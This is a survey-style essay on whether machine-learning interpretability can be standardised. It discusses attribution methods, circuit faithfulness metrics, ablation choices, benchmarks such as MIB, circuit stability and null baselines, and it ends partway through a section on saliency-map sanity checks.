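# Can interpretability research be standardised? Metrics, ground truth, predictive validity and accountability

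## What an interpretability standard would have to settle

Interpretability researchers try to explain why a machine-learning model produces the outputs it does. The developers of a modern neural network write a training procedure rather than the network's rules. The procedure adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that determine how it transforms an input) until the outputs score well enough. The developers then have a working system but usually no account of how it works. Interpretability researchers try to recover such an account from the finished model, or to build models simple enough to read directly. Many of them use "explainability" for the same activity.

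In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) argue that people need explanations when designers cannot fully specify what a system should do. Nobody can list in advance every way a credit-scoring system might discriminate, but people who can see its reasons can check them for problems the specification left out. Where mistakes have minor consequences, or where long use has established trust, as in sorting letters by postal code, they see no need for an explanation. They also find little agreement on what interpretability is or how to measure it. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review by researchers from companies and universities, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) still complain that their field often treats hypotheses about a network as conclusions.

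### What the methods produce

Any common yardstick would have to fit outputs that look very little alike. The most familiar is the feature attribution, which scores each part of an input by its influence on the output. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a method called LIME that explains one prediction at a time: it fits a simple model that imitates the complicated one in the neighbourhood of that prediction. Another family of methods borrows the Shapley value from game theory. It treats the features as players in a team and shares the output among them according to what each one adds, averaged over every order in which they could join. For a linear model, which is just a weighted sum, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, give one version of the result as

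φᵢ = βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ),

where βᵢ is the weight of feature i, xᵢ its value for this person and μᵢ its average. If a model adds 2 points of risk per year of age and the average applicant is 40, a 50-year-old's age receives an attribution of 20 points.

A probe is a small separate model that researchers train to read a chosen concept from a network's internal activity. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), the researchers ran names through the Llama-2 language models, recorded the internal activity at the end of each name, and fitted a linear regression from that activity to latitude and longitude, or to a date. If the regression also works on names it was not fitted to, the information is present in the network in an easily readable form. The paper cautions that this does not show that the network uses the information.

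Researchers using a sparse autoencoder (SAE) do not choose the concept beforehand. An SAE is a second network that represents a model's internal activity using a few features at a time from a very large dictionary. Its training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises feature activity. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) describes three SAEs trained on the commercial language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest SAE has about 34 million features. One feature responds most strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and more weakly to similar bridges and other monuments. Anthropic, which makes Claude, reports that the feature also responds to discussions of the bridge in Japanese, Chinese and Greek. The label "Golden Gate Bridge" is a human interpretation of those responses, and the researchers had to support it with further tests. The dictionaries were also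 incomplete, and the reconstructions left up to 35% of the variance in the model's activity unexplained.

A circuit is a subset of a network's internal parts and connections that researchers say carries out a given behaviour. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The researchers attributed most of this behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others steer attention away from "John", and a last group copies the remaining name to the output. The circuit passed some of the researchers' checks but failed the most demanding. One complication was that backup heads copy the name only after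 researchers disable the usual ones, so testing the network changed the mechanism they were studying.

These outputs support claims of different strength. A successful probe is evidence that information is present. An attribution or a circuit is a claim about what produces the network's output, and checking it requires intervening on the input or the network.

### Three meanings of "standard"

People who want an interpretability standard may want a shared vocabulary, a shared test or a pass mark. A shared vocabulary would ensure that two groups who both report "faithfulness" have measured the same property. A shared test would fix a procedure, its materials and its scoring, so that different groups could compare different methods. A pass mark would set a threshold on such a test and attach consequences to failing it, such as a regulator withholding approval or a hospital declining to buy.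 Groups can agree on vocabulary without agreeing on a test, and they can share a test for years without deciding what score is good enough. But a test needs agreed terms, and a pass mark needs an agreed test, because without one each developer could pick a test that its product passes.

Even the vocabulary is unsettled. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) has a long footnote listing the terms that other papers used for faithfulness or something close to it, including fidelity, trustworthiness, descriptive accuracy, transparency, robustness and, in one case, accountability.

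### An invented lender

The following case is invented. A lender's model refuses exactly those applicants whose income is under 30,000. It has decided on 100 applicants, who live either in the North district or elsewhere:

| | North | Elsewhere | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income under 30,000 (refused) | 48 | 2 | 50 |
| Income of 30,000 or more (accepted) | 3 | 47 | 50 |

The model never reads the district, but an observer who has only the addresses and the decisions might conclude that it refuses people from the North. This false explanation correctly predicts 95 of the 100 decisions (48 refusals and 47 acceptances). The observer can test it by reassigning every applicant's district by coin toss, leaving the incomes unchanged and running the model again. The decisions stay the same, so the district explanation now gets only about half of them right (usually between 40 and 60), while the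 income explanation still gets all 100.

The same thing happens to real attribution methods. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, using data on 25,535 people from a US health survey. They left body mass index out of the model, then compared two ways of computing Shapley values. The method they call observational preserves the correlations in the data, and it still gave body mass index some of the credit because it correlates with features the model uses. The interventional method breaks those correlations, much as the coin toss does, and gave it none. They then used loan data to test which method's ranking of features would better help an applicant look less risky to the model. Replacing the top-ranked features with average values lowered the predicted risk far more under the interventional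 ranking.

The observation about the North is still useful to anyone worried about discrimination, because the invented model refuses 48 of 51 northerners and only 2 of 49 other applicants. Chen and colleagues make a similar point about sensitive features that a developer has removed from a model but that still affect it through correlated features, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) computes both kinds of Shapley value for a fairness check on US census data. "Northerners are mostly refused" is a true description of the outcomes but a false explanation of why the model refused them.

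### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its decision, and plausible if it convinces people. The district explanation could easily be plausible, for instance to someone who knows that the North is poor. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but not faithful, and the judge takes it for the model's actual reasoning, it may do more damage than no explanation at all.

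They conclude from this that human judgement of an explanation's quality should play no part in measuring faithfulness, which rules out a good deal of common practice. People who need the explanation do not already know how the model works, so they can only report whether it sounds right. They reject comparison with human-written correct answers for the same reason. A model can reach a wrong answer in a strange way, and a faithful explanation should then look strange too.

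They extend the warning to experiments in which people work with a model's help. Suppose a system highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users soon trust the sensible-looking highlights, catch more of the model's errors and perform better, even though the highlights are, by design, a false account of the model's reasoning.

Faithfulness is also insufficient, because a printout of every weight in a network would be perfectly faithful but wouldn't help a loan applicant. *Definitions, methods, and applications in interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019) therefore adds relevancy, which requires an interpretation to give a particular audience insight into a particular problem. A patient, a doctor, a biologist and a statistician may each need a different interpretation of the same genomic model,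 but those interpretations should be consistent with one another.

### Three uses of "predictive"

Much confusion in this literature comes from the word "predictive", which writers apply to explanations, to metrics and to models.

An explanation is predictive if it lets someone forecast what the model will do. Sharkey and colleagues treat this as the basic check on any hypothesis about a network. The lender example shows that the check can be weak, since the false explanation scores 95% on the original applicants and the true one scores 100%. Only the test with reassigned districts separates them clearly.

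A metric is predictive if its scores forecast which explanations will be useful. Suppose a researcher scores decision trees by their depth and prefers shallow ones. The depth score doesn't measure whether doctors make better diagnoses with shallow trees, so that has to be tested separately. Templeton and colleagues had the same problem with their dictionaries. They lacked a "gold-standard method" of judging them, so they relied on the training loss, because low values tended to go with interpretable features. They said they had little confidence that it was the best choice.

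A model is predictive if its predictions are correct, for example if the applicants it refuses would in fact have defaulted. This accuracy has no bearing on whether an explanation of the model is true. The lender's income rule might be a terrible guide to default, and "it refuses incomes under 30,000" would still be a perfect explanation of the rule. Murdoch and colleagues use "predictive accuracy" for how well a model captures the relationships in the data, and "descriptive accuracy" for how well an interpretation captures what the model has learned. They add that practitioners sometimes have to trade one for the other, since simple models are easy to describe but may fit complex data worse. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) calls it a myth that such a trade-off is necessary. The positions are closer than they sound, because Murdoch and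 colleagues claim only that the trade-off sometimes arises.

Which kind of accuracy matters depends on what the explanation is for. Chen and colleagues took gene-expression data from leukaemia patients, simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, trained a model on it and ranked the genes by both kinds of Shapley value. The observational values recovered more of the 40 genes. They were the worse choice for the loan applicant, but they suit a biologist who wants to learn about the genes rather than about that particular model. A standard that declared one of the two methods correct would therefore give some users the wrong method.

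### Who does the testing

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations by how much they involve people. In an application-grounded evaluation, real users do their real task with the explanation available. *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of radiologists trying out software that marks fractures on X-rays. Doshi-Velez and Kim regard success in such an evaluation as strong evidence because it tests the system on its intended task, and they want a comparison with explanations that humans write for the same task. These evaluations require experts' time.

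Human-grounded evaluation uses lay people instead of experts, and a simplified task instead of the real job. Participants may choose the better of two explanations, or work out what would have to change for the model to give a different output. In forward simulation, they receive an input and an explanation and must predict the model's output. Volunteers with the district explanation would do very well at forward simulation on the lender's 100 applicants, so the test has to include cases in which the rival explanations disagree.

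Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people and uses a formal property, such as the depth of a decision tree, as a proxy for the quality of the explanation. It costs little and is easy to repeat, which makes it the obvious candidate for a shared test. But Doshi-Velez and Kim consider it most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the kind of model or property in question. They left open which proxies suit which applications. To find out, they proposed a large table of real tasks against methods, with the measured performance in each cell, and conceded that filling it would be expensive.

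Tests without people are also difficult because a model trained on real data usually has no independently known correct explanation to compare with. Some researchers therefore plant a known mechanism in a model first. Reported results also depend on the details of scoring, even when papers use the same name for what they study. Wang and colleagues report that GPT-2 small ranks the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of their sentences. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which uses the same model and the same kind of sentence, reports an accuracy of 79.7% and treats that as normal. To compare explanations of this behaviour across papers, researchers would first have to agree on the sentences and on what counts as a success.

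### How good is good enough

Jacovi and Goldberg argue against requiring explanations to be perfectly faithful. An explanation simplifies the model, so it loses information, and a determined critic will always find inputs on which the explanation and the model disagree. Many papers had refuted methods this way, which Jacovi and Goldberg consider unproductive. They want a graded measure that lets researchers call a method "sufficiently faithful" for a given use. The grade might differ between tasks, so a method could be good enough for classifying the sentiment of film reviews but not for answering questions. It might also differ between regions of the input space. They leave the formal definition of the measure to others.

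A graded measure still needs a cut-off when a decision depends on it, and some laws already require organisations to explain their decisions to the people affected. Suppose a regulator required explanations to predict 90% of a lender's decisions. The explanation "it refuses people from the North" would pass with 95% on past applicants, but would fail with about 50% if the districts were reassigned.

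## Faithfulness metrics and why they disagree

Reassigning the invented lender's districts by coin toss was a removal test, because it removed any information the model could have got from the district. Most faithfulness metrics work the same way. A researcher removes whatever the explanation identifies as important, runs the model again and measures how much the output changes. Researchers call this removal an ablation, and apply it to the internal parts of networks as well as to parts of inputs.

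### Deleting parts of an input

A deletion score tests an attribution that ranks the parts of an input, such as the regions of a photograph. The researcher removes the top-ranked region, records the model's confidence in its original answer, and repeats this with the next region until nothing is left. The score is the area under the curve of confidence plotted against the share of the input removed. A smaller area is better because confidence drops sharply early on if the ranking is good. An insertion score starts from a blank image and adds regions back in order of importance, so a larger area is better.

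Comprehensiveness and sufficiency apply the same idea to a set of highlighted words. Comprehensiveness is the model's confidence on the whole text minus its confidence on the text without the highlighted words, and it should be large. Sufficiency is the model's confidence on the whole text minus its confidence on the highlighted words alone, and it should be small.

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can disagree about the same explanation. Suppose a classifier is 95% confident that "a dull and tedious film" is a negative review, and an explanation highlights "dull". Given only that word, the classifier is 92% confident, so sufficiency is 0.03, which is excellent. Without the word, it is still 90% confident because "tedious" remains, so comprehensiveness is 0.05, which is poor. Both scores are correct, because either adjective is enough for this classifier, which makes "dull" sufficient but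 not necessary. A researcher who reports only one score leaves out one of those two facts.

### What goes in the gap

Most models need a value for every feature, so a researcher who removes one has to put something in its place. The invented lender's model accepts an applicant who earns 45,000. If the researcher replaces that income with zero, the model refuses, and income looks decisive. If the researcher uses the average income of the 100 applicants, say 35,000, the model still accepts, and income looks irrelevant, even though it is the only feature the model uses. If the researcher uses the income of a randomly chosen applicant, the model refuses half the time, since 50 of the 100 earn less than 30,000. These three ordinary replacements make income look fully important, unimportant and half important for the same decision by the same model.

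A more general objection is that removing parts of an input creates inputs unlike those the model was trained on. An image classifier trained on photographs won't necessarily behave sensibly on a photograph with grey squares in it. Its confidence may fall because the squares cover something important or because the picture is unlike its training data, and the deletion score doesn't distinguish between these causes. The problem also arises at different stages of deletion and insertion tests, because deletion starts with nearly intact photographs and insertion with nearly blank ones. The same attribution can therefore do well on one test and badly on the other.

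Researchers can make the replacement more natural by blurring a region instead of blacking it out, borrowing values from other real inputs, or filling the gap with a generative model. Borrowed values can still produce unrealistic combinations, such as a 19-year-old with a pensioner's income. A generative model that can infer the missing content from its surroundings puts back the information the researcher wanted to remove.

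Hooker and colleagues proposed a more drastic fix, "Remove and Retrain" (ROAR). The researcher removes the features that an explanation ranks highest, retrains the model from scratch on the altered data, and compares its accuracy with the original model's. Since the new model is trained on inputs with these features removed, a drop in accuracy can no longer be due to such inputs being unfamiliar. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, object that people often use explanations when they have no access to the underlying model and so cannot retrain it.

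A second objection is that the retrained model is a different model. Suppose the lender's model learned its rule from 100 past decisions that followed the rule exactly. With incomes removed, a retrained model can use the district instead and still get 95 of the 100 right. Accuracy drops by only five points, so income looks like a minor influence on the original model, even though that model uses only income. ROAR measures how much the remaining features reveal about the right answers, so its result is largely about the data, while the other removal metrics at least test the original model.

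### Conflicting attributions

This matters to practitioners because attribution methods often disagree. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists in US technology and finance companies, all of whom used methods such as LIME and Shapley values at work. Of these, 22 said they almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. By this they meant that the methods named different top features, ranked them differently, or differed on whether a feature counted for or against the outcome. One data scientist had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another. They did not count differences in the numbers themselves, which 24 of the 25 thought were not comparable between methods.

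The paper turns these complaints into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common, so two top-five lists with three shared features score 0.6. Stricter measures also require the same rank or the same sign. Krishna and colleagues applied the measures to six explanation methods on four datasets and found that the methods often disagreed, across kinds of model and data. The researchers also showed conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

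*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) responds by adding agreement between explanation methods to the model's training objective, so that a developer can decide how much disagreement to tolerate. This may spare practitioners some confusion, and the paper treats explanations as one signal among several checks. But two methods can agree on a false explanation. If both wrongly gave the lender's district the most credit, their feature agreement would be perfect.

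Using a removal metric to settle a disagreement between attribution methods requires choosing what replaces the removed input, and attribution methods make similar choices internally. LIME, for example, perturbs the input and measures how the output changes. A method that perturbs inputs in the same way as the metric has an advantage, even if its explanations are no better.

### Scoring a circuit

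Researchers who study circuits usually turn the test around. They keep the circuit, ablate the rest of the network and check whether the behaviour survives. For the sentence about Mary and John, they measure the logit difference: the raw score the network gives to "Mary" minus the raw score it gives to "John". A common way to turn this into a faithfulness score is

faithfulness = (circuit alone − everything ablated) / (full model − everything ablated).

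A circuit that does no better than a fully ablated network scores 0, and one that matches the full model scores 1. Here is an invented circuit, tested on one sentence with two replacements for the ablated activity:

| Replacement | Full model | Circuit alone | Everything ablated | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average activity over many sentences | 4.0 | 3.3 | 0.5 | (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 0.8 |
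| Zeros | 4.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 | (1.0 + 1.0) / (4.0 + 1.0) = 0.4 |

Both rows use the same network, sentence and circuit, but different replacement values. The replacement changes the circuit's inputs and also the baseline, since a network full of zeros gives "John" the higher score in this example. A paper that used averages would report that the circuit recovers 80% of the behaviour, and a paper that used zeros would report 40%.

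Faithfulness scores can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a circuit in one small language model with a faithfulness of 3.48 and a circuit in another model with 0.07. A circuit can score above 1 when it leaves out components that suppress the answer. As the researchers lowered the threshold for including components, the scores moved towards 1, though not steadily.

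### How far the ablation moves the score

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six choices behind any faithfulness test. Researchers must choose how finely to divide the network, and whether to ablate whole components or only the connections between them. They must choose the replacement values and the positions in the text where they will apply them. They must also choose whether to damage a normal run or repair a corrupted one, and whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two made the same six choices.

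Miller and colleagues then re-tested the GPT-2 small circuit for the Mary and John sentences. Wang and colleagues had reported that it recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference, using a simpler ratio that does not subtract the fully ablated network's logit difference. They had ablated whole components, although their hypothesis was about the connections between them. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead, the scores rose substantially. The version that best matches the original hypothesis, with connections ablated at the specified positions, gave a median score well above 100%. Scores were lower when they replaced activity with activity from another sentence (resampling) instead of averages, and when they ablated at every position in the text. Scores also rose with the number of sentences used to compute the averages.

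The order of averaging and dividing also mattered. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all sentences and then took the ratio. Taking the ratio for each sentence and then averaging gives much higher figures. In an invented example with two sentences, the full model's logit differences are 4.0 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3.0 and 0.5. The ratio of the averages is 1.75/2.05, or about 85%. The separate ratios are 75% and 500%, which average to about 288%. Miller and colleagues found single sentences on which the real circuit scored tens of thousands of percent. Because a circuit can have a good average while scoring far too low on some sentences and far too high on others, Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst cases as well.

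Even when a network's algorithm is known, the circuit it appears to need can depend on the ablation. Miller and colleagues showed this on tiny networks compiled from written programs. One network computes, at each position in a string, the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only information about position. Resampling the connection from another string leaves that information intact, because it is the same in every string, so the network still works and the connection appears unnecessary. Zeroing the connection destroys the information, and the network fails. An earlier study had used the circuit required under zeroing as the correct answer when grading three search methods that rely on resampling, and all three seemed to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues graded them against the circuit required under resampling, all three were perfect.

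So even knowing the whole program did not settle which connections belong to the circuit. Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation helps define the task. Replacing activations with their averages over similar sentences keeps whatever those sentences share, including that a name comes next, so the circuit only has to pick the right name. Replacing them with zeros removes that information, so the circuit also has to determine that a name is needed. A researcher might reasonably want to study either task.

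### A shared benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) fixes most of these choices so that researchers can compare methods on equal terms. It has four tasks: sentences of the Mary and John kind, two-digit addition and subtraction, simple multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. It uses four open language models, from GPT-2 small to the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and a small model trained to contain a known circuit. Every prompt has a fixed partner, called a counterfactual input, which supplies the replacement activity. Part of the test data is private, and researchers submit their results to a public leaderboard.

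One track of the benchmark compares methods for finding circuits. Mueller and colleagues observe that researchers had been using "faithfulness" for two different aims, so they define a metric for each. Both metrics apply the normalised formula given earlier at a range of circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the network's connections upwards, so that nobody can improve a score by choosing a convenient size. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and the line at 1, and zero is best. The difference matters when faithfulness exceeds 1. At any given size, a circuit with a faithfulness of 2 adds twice as much to CPR as one that copies the model exactly, but under CMD it is as bad as a circuit with a faithfulness of 0, since both are a distance of 1 from the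 model. CPR therefore suits a researcher looking for the parts that help with a task, while CMD suits one who wants to explain everything the model does, including its errors.

The best method overall was EAP-IG, a version of edge attribution patching (EAP). EAP uses gradients to estimate how much the output would change if a given connection carried the counterfactual activity. EAP-IG averages these gradients over several steps between the original and the counterfactual input. For the Mary and John sentences in GPT-2 small, it reached a CMD of 0.03, against 0.75 for random circuits. Computing each connection's effect exactly, which is far slower, gave 0.02 on GPT-2 small but a much worse 0.49 on the same task in Qwen-2.5, another language model. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this is because they could run the exact method on fewer examples, and because it tests connections one at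 a time, while a circuit test ablates many at once.

The replacement used during the search greatly affected the score. On the same GPT-2 small task, plain EAP scored 0.03 when it searched with counterfactual inputs and 0.29 when it searched with averages. Mueller and colleagues had expected this difference, partly because the benchmark also uses counterfactual inputs for evaluation.

The other track concerns single variables inside a computation. A researcher might propose that a model adding two numbers stores whether to carry the one in certain features of its internal activity. To test this, the benchmark runs the model on 17 + 25 but overwrites those features with their values from 30 + 47, where there is nothing to carry. If the proposal is right, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the percentage of such swaps in which the model gives the predicted answer.

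Distributed alignment search, a method that learns its features using the proposed variable as a guide, did best almost everywhere. SAE features did no better than neurons, meaning here the ordinary dimensions of the model's activity. This is awkward for a popular technique, but the test only covered variables that researchers had specified in advance, and people often use SAEs to look for things they have not thought of. None of the methods found convincing evidence of a carry variable. The ranking also depends on the summary statistic. On the easier science questions with the Gemma-2 model, distributed alignment search averaged 88 across layers for locating the answer, against 82 for neurons, 70 for SAE features and 63 for swapping the entire activity vector. In each method's best layer, swapping the entire vector scored 100, neurons 99, distributed alignment search 94 and SAE features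 89. Swapping the entire vector at the right layer transfers the answer, but it also transfers other variables.

The organisers of the BlackboxNLP workshop then turned the benchmark into a competition. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports entries from three teams on circuits and one on variables. One team averaged the scores of several search methods. Another repeated the scoring on resampled training data and discarded connections whose effect kept changing sign. Both approaches did well, though there was little room left to improve on CMD. The averaging team's best method scored 0.04 on multiple-choice questions in Qwen-2.5, compared with 0.05 for the best earlier method. That team submitted results for only three of the eleven combinations of task and language model. The sign-filtering method matched or slightly improved on the best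 earlier CMD in several combinations, but its 0.45 on multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1 was worse than plain EAP's 0.09.

### Different data, different circuit

Whether a lead of 0.01 means anything depends on how much the results would change if a team repeated its search. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this for the EAP family on three standard language tasks and three models. They resampled the original dataset with replacement 100 times (the bootstrap) and searched for a circuit each time. They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The average was 0.561, at which two circuits of 100 connections each would share about 72.

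Much of this variation starts with the individual connections. In GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues calculated the exact effect of each connection on every prompt. The standard deviation across prompts was often close to half the mean, and with EAP's gradient-based estimates it often exceeded the mean. A search method then averages these effects and applies a cut-off, so a small change in the data can change which connections end up in the circuit.

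Changing the settings had a larger effect. In a version of Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters, Méloux and colleagues looked for the circuit that completes a range of years with a later year. With one setting of EAP-IG, they found a circuit of 28 connections that gave a different answer from the full model on 19% of prompts. With a different averaging method and a different replacement, they found a circuit of 10 connections that did so on 20% of prompts. The two circuits' faithfulness scores were nearly the same, but their Jaccard index was 0.086, so they have almost nothing in common as descriptions of the network. On the Mary and John task, the circuits found in this model gave a different answer from the full model on 69% to 82% of prompts, so the low overlap there may only show that the search didn't find any circuits worth comparing.

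Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers report the average Jaccard index over at least 100 bootstrap samples, and they tentatively propose 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. They also note that the index counts every connection equally, so it would understate the stability of a circuit whose core stays the same while its peripheral connections change.

The overlap measure also has hidden settings, such as how ties are broken. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to predict the next step of simple proofs in Lean, a formal proof language. They tested whether a normal network and one trained with 75% of its weights held at zero used the same attention heads. For each network, they listed the ten heads with the most routing connections in the extracted circuit. The lists had an average Jaccard index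 of 0.666, which seems to be good evidence of a shared mechanism. But many heads had equal scores, and the software broke ties by taking heads in numerical order, which favoured the same head numbers in both networks. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, without changing the circuits or the scores, the index fell to 0.028.

Comparing groups of connections gave a similarity index of 0.163, while random selection weighted by the same scores gave 0.155. Without that baseline, a reader might have taken 0.163 as a sign of modest similarity.

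Other claims in the same study held up better. Sheng and Fu ranked three training conditions by the size of the resulting circuits, and the ranking stayed the same when they repeated the extraction and when they changed how they represented attention. They also identified components that appeared in the circuits for proofs combining several rules but not in the circuits for the separate rules. Removing these components from the sparse network reduced its accuracy on the combined proofs from 97.5–100% to 29.5–94%, depending on the task, while accuracy on single-rule proofs stayed at 99.5% or above. It seems easier to measure how large a circuit is, or what the network can no longer do when part of it is removed, than to establish that two networks use the same parts.

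### When the better score goes to the worse circuit

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether choosing the circuit with the highest faithfulness, from several of the same size found by a search, picks the one that best reproduces the model's behaviour. They scored each circuit's faithfulness on 100 prompts by how closely its full set of output probabilities matched the model's. Then, on 100 new prompts, they counted how often the circuit gave the same answer as the model or, for the task of completing a range of years, a valid later year. They call a pair of circuits misranked if the one with the higher faithfulness score did worse on the new prompts.

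They ran four search methods on four tasks with published circuits. EAP and EAP-IG are the gradient methods described above. ACDC removes connections one at a time and restores those whose removal matters, and Edge-SP learns during training which connections to keep. The table shows the share of misranked pairs for three replacements, and how far the chosen circuit fell short on average under resampling.

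| Search method | Misranked, resampling | Average shortfall, resampling | Misranked, averages | Misranked, zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.82 points | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.10 points | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.87 points | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 1.96 points | 18.8% | 42.9% |

The range of 13.2% to 24.4% under resampling is less serious than it sounds because the shortfalls are generally small. Geng and colleagues ran each new prompt three times, so on a task with one answer per prompt, 0.87 points is fewer than three answers in 300. Some misrankings of that size may be noise. But when they made variants of published circuits by swapping connections in and out, 333 of the 2,879 misranked pairs under resampling had a gap of at least five points. When they used zeros as the replacement, the score misranked 53.4% of pairs on the year task,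 and the higher-scoring circuit was on average 25.5 points worse.

Other scoring formulas did not help much. Across the four search methods, the score based on output probabilities misranked 18.0% of pairs under resampling, compared with 16.4% and 17.6% for two other common scores. Sometimes all three scores ranked the worse circuit higher.

Geng and colleagues attribute the misranking of circuits to what they call context distortion. The parts of a circuit normally receive signals from the rest of the network, but during the test they receive replacements, which change what they compute. A circuit can therefore score well because it works well with the replacements, even if it is a poorer account of the network in normal use. To check this, the researchers took 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the original signals around both circuits, without changing the circuits themselves. In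 96 cases they found a restoration that corrected the ranking and also worked on new prompts. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the eligible groups of signals was enough.

This is good evidence that the context can decide the ranking, but weaker evidence that context distortion explains most misrankings, because the researchers chose pairs with a persistent error and allowed up to 50 attempts per pair. The result would be more persuasive with a count of how often the same search overturns a correct ranking.

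The word "worse" needs care because Geng and colleagues also used resampling to measure behaviour on the new prompts, so their behavioural test involves a distorted context too. They acknowledge this, and add that a circuit can match the model's answers without being the mechanism that produces them. Under resampling, then, they found that two reasonable tests of the same circuits often disagree about which circuit is better. Their behavioural test is also demanding. The published circuit for completing Python documentation gave the model's answer only 34% of the time, and several of the automatic methods did slightly better.

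### Would a convention settle it?

If everyone used the same ablation, it would remove one source of confusion. Nobody can compare the scores from the seven studies that Miller and colleagues examined, because a difference between two scores might come from the circuits or from any of six methodological choices. MIB has shown that researchers can agree on prompts, replacements and circuit sizes for a competition, and that the resulting scores separate good search methods from random ones by a wide margin.

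But a convention would make scores comparable, not necessarily correct. If the standard were resampling, the misrankings in the first column of the table above would remain, and so would the variation that Méloux and colleagues found when they changed only the data. Over several rounds of competition, researchers would also get better at finding circuits that hold up under the standard ablation but not necessarily under others. EAP's CMD is 0.03 with counterfactual inputs and 0.29 with averages, partly because the counterfactual test matches the way EAP searches, and a leaderboard that used averages might well have ranked the methods differently.

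A single ablation convention would also not suit every question. Someone who wants to know how GPT-2 small chooses between two names should use mean or resample ablation, while someone who also wants to know how it decides that a name is needed should use zero ablation. It would make more sense to standardise which ablation goes with each kind of claim, and to require at least one other ablation alongside it. The standard would also require papers to report the rule for breaking ties, the score of a random circuit of the same size, and the overlap between circuits found on resampled data. These are easy to report except for the overlap, which requires running the search 100 times.

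If averages were the standard, every paper on the invented circuit would report 0.8 and omit the 0.4, losing the information in the gap between them. Averages preserve whatever is the same in all the sentences, while zeros remove it. A circuit whose score drops from 0.8 to 0.4 when zeros replace averages therefore probably depends on background signals from parts of the network that the researchers left out of their diagram.

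## Null baselines: whether a method can tell something from nothing

Sheng and Fu could judge the overlap between their two networks only by comparing it with a random selection. This was their null baseline, a case with nothing to find, where a sound method should report nothing. A high score means little without a null baseline, because a method that searches enough possibilities will usually find something.

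Suppose a researcher shuffles the invented lender's 100 decisions among the applicants, so that they no longer depend on anything, then searches 200 irrelevant facts, such as whether an applicant was born on an even date, for the one that best matches the refusals. If each fact is true of half the applicants, a given fact will match about 50 decisions, but the best of the 200 will typically match about 65. Someone who searched only the real decisions and found a rule that fit 65 of them might take it for a partial explanation.

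### Saliency maps of random networks

A saliency map is a feature attribution drawn as a picture that highlights the pixels with the most influence on an image classifier's answer. Researchers had often judged these maps by eye. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether the maps depend on what the network has learned.

For their weight test, they took a network trained to classify photographs and replaced its learned weights with random numbers in 17 stages, starting with the layers nearest the output. They recomputed the maps after each stage. By the end, none of the learned weights remained, so a map that explained the network's learned behaviour should no longer have resembled the original.

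For their label test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of two sets of small images and trained networks on them. The networks memorised over 95% of the false labels but did no better than chance on new images. The researchers then compared the maps for these networks with those for normally trained ones. They give the example of a method that explains diagnoses from CT scans. If its explanations stay the same after the diagnoses are assigned at random, they cannot be about the relation between scan and diagnosis.

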